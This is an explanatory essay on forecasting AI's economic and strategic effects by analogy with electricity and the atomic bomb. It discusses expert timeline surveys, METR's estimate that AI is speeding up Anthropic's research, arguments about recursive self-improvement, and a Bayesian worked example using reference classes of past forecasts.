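AI's measured economic effects have lagged well behind its capability, and in software the cause resembles the slow reorganization of factories that David blamed for the delay in electricity's effects. But adoption has been much faster than it was for electricity. Electric motors took about 16 years to supply 5 percent of American factory power, whereas AI was helping with a similar share of work tasks three years after ChatGPT appeared. AI companies' revenue has also beaten even very optimistic forecasts, though customers may be paying for experiments that never make them more productive.

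The length of the lag is still unknown. Productivity in American manufacturing surged nearly 40 years after the first factory motors, and AI of the present kind has been in wide use for only four. Four years without a large effect is consistent with a long wait like electricity's, a surge in the next few years, or an effect that stays small. Wise found that a technology's effects are harder to forecast than the technology itself, but for AI the effects have recently been easier to forecast. The accuracy of the cautious forecasts is less impressive than it looks, though, because "no large effect yet" is an easy prediction to get right in the first few years.

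### Current expectations

The same panel that Todd used gave its latest views in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put an 80 percent chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it comes by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must be on public sale and outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The experts thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and gave this a 35 percent chance. They gave another 35 percent to AI mattering more than that, on a scale comparable to farming or the rise of humans.

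One of the panel's forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the tasks take a human. Experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines became slightly shorter again in August. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues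 (2026) thought that an AI researcher better than any human team would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These dates have been coming closer, unlike the forecast dates for the Soviet bomb, which stayed five years away as time passed.

The November change depended mostly on one measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4 percent. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which would mean AI alone had multiplied the pace by only about 1.2. The dates forecast by Lifland's group also assume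 that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, calculates that allowing for a slowdown makes the median date for AI that can automate all white-collar work seven to nine months later.

The panel and the AI Futures Project both describe AI that can do nearly all office work, so differences in definition can't explain the two-decade gap between their forecasts. Recent accuracy doesn't show which forecast is more reliable either. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. People who expected faster progress did better in Todd's results, but those results cover 18 months in which one trend drove most of the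 outcomes. Gerard O'Neill's forecast of space colonies also shows how badly a forecaster can overcorrect for other people's caution. Todd may already have done so with his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

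## Whether the record of electricity and nuclear weapons applies to AI

Forecasters whose dates for AI differ by two decades often defend those dates by citing history. Some compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories, and others with the atomic bomb, which changed war in a few days. Both comparisons may fail if AI can speed up its own development, and some writers would rather study what AI is doing now than use analogies.

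### AI as the new electricity

The AI researcher Andrew Ng popularized the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in 2017. When Ding and Dafoe searched for those exact words in January 2020, they got about 37,000 results.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, develops the comparison with electricity most fully. It argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations have to redesign their work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors. Narayanan's slides for the paper divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users try the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves, and people later adapt their habits and institutions. Test scores measure only the first stage, which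 can move quickly while the others don't.

In September 2026 Narayanan applied this argument to software. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would surge and engineers would become obsolete. He writes that many companies have since reached that point, but neither happened. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people to do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. The GitHub study in which AI users produced far more code but only 30 percent more releases fits his account well.

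*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the paper, accepts that effects may arrive gradually "at first" but objects to concluding from this that AI is like past technologies. The objection is fair, because either slow or fast change can follow a slow start. Factory motors had little visible effect on national productivity for nearly 40 years, then may have had a large effect within ten years.

The comparison also depends on why electricity spread slowly. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, many factories were delayed more by the lack of cheap power than by the difficulty of reorganizing. AI reaches offices over the existing internet, which may be why people have adopted it much faster than factories adopted electric motors. That leaves only the redesign of work as a cause of delay. Unlike a motor, AI might also do some of that redesign.

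Ding and Dafoe apply the electricity comparison to military power. Navies and armies used electricity for wireless, searchlights, submarines and gun aiming, and its use took many decades to spread through their branches. Electricity also let factories make more weapons. Ding and Dafoe argue that countries with a strong civilian electrical industry gained the most. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it lacked the industry to exploit electricity fully. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

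If AI follows this pattern, it will change armed forces slowly and in many ways, and will favour countries with strong AI industries over latecomers hoping to leap ahead. Russia lagged Britain in much besides electricity, so to isolate electricity's effect, Ding and Dafoe compare how the two countries adopted submarines, a narrower technology. Their evidence still comes mostly from one technology and two countries. But they do show that the usual evidence is narrow, since a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity.

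### AI as a new kind of bomb

The argument for comparing AI with the bomb is about thresholds like critical mass, below which a chain reaction dies out and above which it grows.

AI research might have a similar threshold. Suppose each round of improvements lets AI make another round 0.8 times as large. All the rounds together add up to five times the first, or 1/(1 − 0.8). If each round is instead 1.1 times as large as the one before, the rounds keep growing, and the tenth after the first is 2.6 times as large as the first. A fairly small difference in AI's research ability could determine which happens, and whoever crossed the threshold first might gain a large lead before rivals could respond.

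Some capabilities could also matter as soon as someone has them. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities and restricted it to more secure research systems, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). A government with a model that could break into most of a rival's computers would not have to wait for offices or factories to reorganize.

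Narayanan and Kapoor deny in a 2025 post that any "capability threshold" will "lead to sudden impacts". Their account of slow adoption is convincing for office work but less so for hacking, where one organization can do a lot of damage without anyone else adopting AI.

Even the bomb changed less at once than the comparison suggests. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and during that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Deterrence as Brodie described it needed stockpiles and ways to deliver bombs after an attack, which took years to build. AI forecasters also have no calculation like the one for critical mass. Frisch and Peierls had a formula for it, and even a large error in their result did not change their conclusion. Nobody has a formula for whether the next round of AI research will be 0.8 or 1.1 times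 as large as the last, and a small error in that ratio can reverse the forecast, because successive rounds shrink if it stays below 1 and grow if it stays above 1.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether AI speeds up its own development is partly an empirical question, and in the autumn of 2026 three leading companies gave different answers.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate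 to become the main bottlenecks.

OpenAI published more measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The subtitle refers to the unevenness of what AI can do. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

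Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but says AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if recursive self-improvement is loosely defined as AI helping to build its successors, because an AI that helps scientists find bugs does this even if some other step holds up the whole process. But Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with faster releases, which is harder to reconcile with October's finding unless a lot changed in a few weeks.

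The main evidence for a large speed-up is METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

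Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The index also covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

### How far a doubling could go

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods while computing power grows as before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2).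 If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. Without extra computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, and raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

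Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, similarly argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the bomb in half the time, because they would still have had to wait for uranium and plutonium from the big plants. This supports Cotra's calculation, but it is also a reason to expect bottlenecks, since more thinking would have helped less and less while the plants ran at the same speed.

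The calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate because it squares the speed-up in methods. If AI has multiplied overall progress by only 1.2, which METR's range allows, methods are improving 1.4 times as fast and the formula gives a labour speed-up of about two.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Both extrapolate from about a year of faster progress at one company. But in Cotra's model, each discovery takes more work than the last, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

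Narayanan had warned in September against several steps in this reasoning. He argued that handing tasks to AI does not automate a whole process, and that automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. By most measures, science as a whole has slowed even as individual scientists have become more productive. If every researcher uses similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike. METR's assessment, published two months later, is evidence against one of these objections, since progress on Anthropic's tests did speed up. It is much weaker evidence about progress in anything the tests don't measure.

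### Direct evidence instead of analogies

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks AI forecasters have trusted their trend lines too much, and he wants them to rely on data from inside the AI companies. The economics blogger who introduced *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam 2026) credits him with foreseeing cheap solar power and batteries long before most people did.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two measures of the longest task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Extending METR's measurements gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's is about 9 minutes.

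A gap that large suggests the two measures capture different things. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to check the answer, but a researcher at work may ask for something vague or impossible. If more than one request in five is impossible, no AI or person can complete 80 percent of requests, whatever their length. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead. His figures are still a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 26-hour score can replace an employee for three days.

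Better measurements may not settle the matter soon. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. One reason is that models now get nearly full marks on many tests.

Direct evidence also describes the present, so a forecaster has to assume how the present will continue. That assumption usually comes from past cases, whether or not the forecaster names them. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission had direct evidence from a surge in reactor orders, but its forecast for 1980 was still far too high. Counting the plants already running or planned would have produced a more accurate forecast. AI models take much less time to build than reactors, so counting the models now in training would help with forecasts for next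 year but not for 2035.

### What helped earlier forecasters

Successful forecasts of electricity, nuclear weapons and later technologies often relied on known physics, a small number of decision-makers or a measured trend. Forecasts of AI can rely on each of these only partly.

| Advantage | Forecasts it helped | Whether AI forecasters have it |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | That a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235, not tons | Not for the abilities or effects that matter most |
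| Few decision-makers | An arms race, and deterrence | For building the best models, but not for using them |
| A measured trend | Cheap computing and communication by 2000 | For test scores, but barely for economic effects |

AI developers can predict fairly well how much extra computing power will reduce a model's errors in predicting text. They can't calculate from this when a model will be able to run a research project, let alone how employers will use such a model.

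Only a few companies train the most capable models, so forecasters can study their plans. But decisions by a few people are predictable only when their interests clearly favor one choice. In July 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident. Someone extending a trend in June would not have predicted the pause. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power that Astra-type models used for this kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by moving other models onto the spare machines. So even an insider who foresaw the restriction might have wrongly expected total activity to collapse.

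The trend in test scores gives AI forecasters their greatest advantage, and those who extended it have mostly been right so far. It resembles the trend in computing costs that Kahn and Wiener used in 1967. The trend helps less in predicting employment or politics. There, forecasters are much like Pinchot and Ford in that they have a technology that works and must guess what millions of people will do with it.

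### Objections to learning from two cases

Two technologies are too few to estimate how often forecasts succeed, and these two differ in almost every way. People can cite electricity to support a forecast of slow change from AI, or nuclear weapons to support a forecast of sudden change.

Hindsight also affects the choice of electricity as a comparison. Economists coined the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s, when they already knew that electricity had mattered, whereas applying the term to AI is still a forecast. In 1954 Lynceus expected atomic power to transform the economy, and a list of promising technologies from that year would surely have included it. Leaving out such disappointments makes it look as though these technologies always deliver if people wait long enough. Scholars also disagree about which successes to count. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft because aircraft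 engines have a limited variety of uses, but note that some scholars include aircraft.

People can also change the outcome by forecasting it. OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Edison's announcement of his lamp, this target is partly a forecast and partly a plan that the company is spending money to carry out. Warnings could have the opposite effect if governments or companies slow down in response.

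These are good reasons to be wary of any single analogy, but people who ignored past cases altogether have often done worse. American analysts who judged in 1957 and 1958 whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons would have done better by always answering no, and a simple extrapolation from the Manhattan Project would have predicted the date of the Soviet bomb better than the experts did. Most of these forecasters had reasons to think their case was special, and the reasons were often true but mattered less than the forecasters thought.

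### From a track record to a probability

The track record of past forecasts can serve as a starting point that a reader adjusts as new evidence arrives. For example, several of the large studies found that 35 to 45 percent of forecasts came true, so a reader might start by giving a 40 percent chance to a forecast that AI will add at least one percentage point a year to American productivity growth by 2035. An outside evaluator might then find that AI has doubled the pace of research at one company. The reader might judge that this finding had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the forecast is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false, making it three times as likely if the forecast is true.

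Out of 100 such forecasts, 40 would be true. The evidence would appear for 24 of those and for 12 of the 60 false ones, so the forecast is true in 24 of the 36 cases where the evidence appears, or 67 percent. The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. The evidence is three times as likely when the forecast is true, so the odds become 2 to 1, which is also 67 percent.

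The answer depends heavily on the starting rate:

| Reference class | Share that came true | After the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu graded them | 7% | 18% |
| Forecasts about the economy in Mullins's study | 19% | 41% |
| Three science-fiction writers on technology's effects | 35% | 62% |
| The round figure in the example | 40% | 67% |
| The same writers on what technology could do | 51% | 76% |
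| Kahn and Wiener on computers and communication | 80% | 92% |

Depending on the reference class, the result ranges from 18 to 92 percent, while the evidence never moves the estimate by more than 27 points. The forecast in the example is about an economic effect, so the classes at 19 and 35 percent fit it best. Mullins also required events to happen close to a predicted date, which is stricter than "by 2035", so the science-fiction writers' 35 percent is probably the better starting point. Someone who picked 80 percent because AI is a kind of computing would be using a record of forecasts about devices to support a forecast about the economy.

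A second finding of the same strength would raise the estimate from 67 to 86 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Cotra, Linch, Mowshowitz and Lifland's group all rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so together they justify multiplying the odds by three only once. The factor of three is a judgement. A reader who thinks that faster AI research has little to do with national productivity might choose 1.5, which would give 50 percent.
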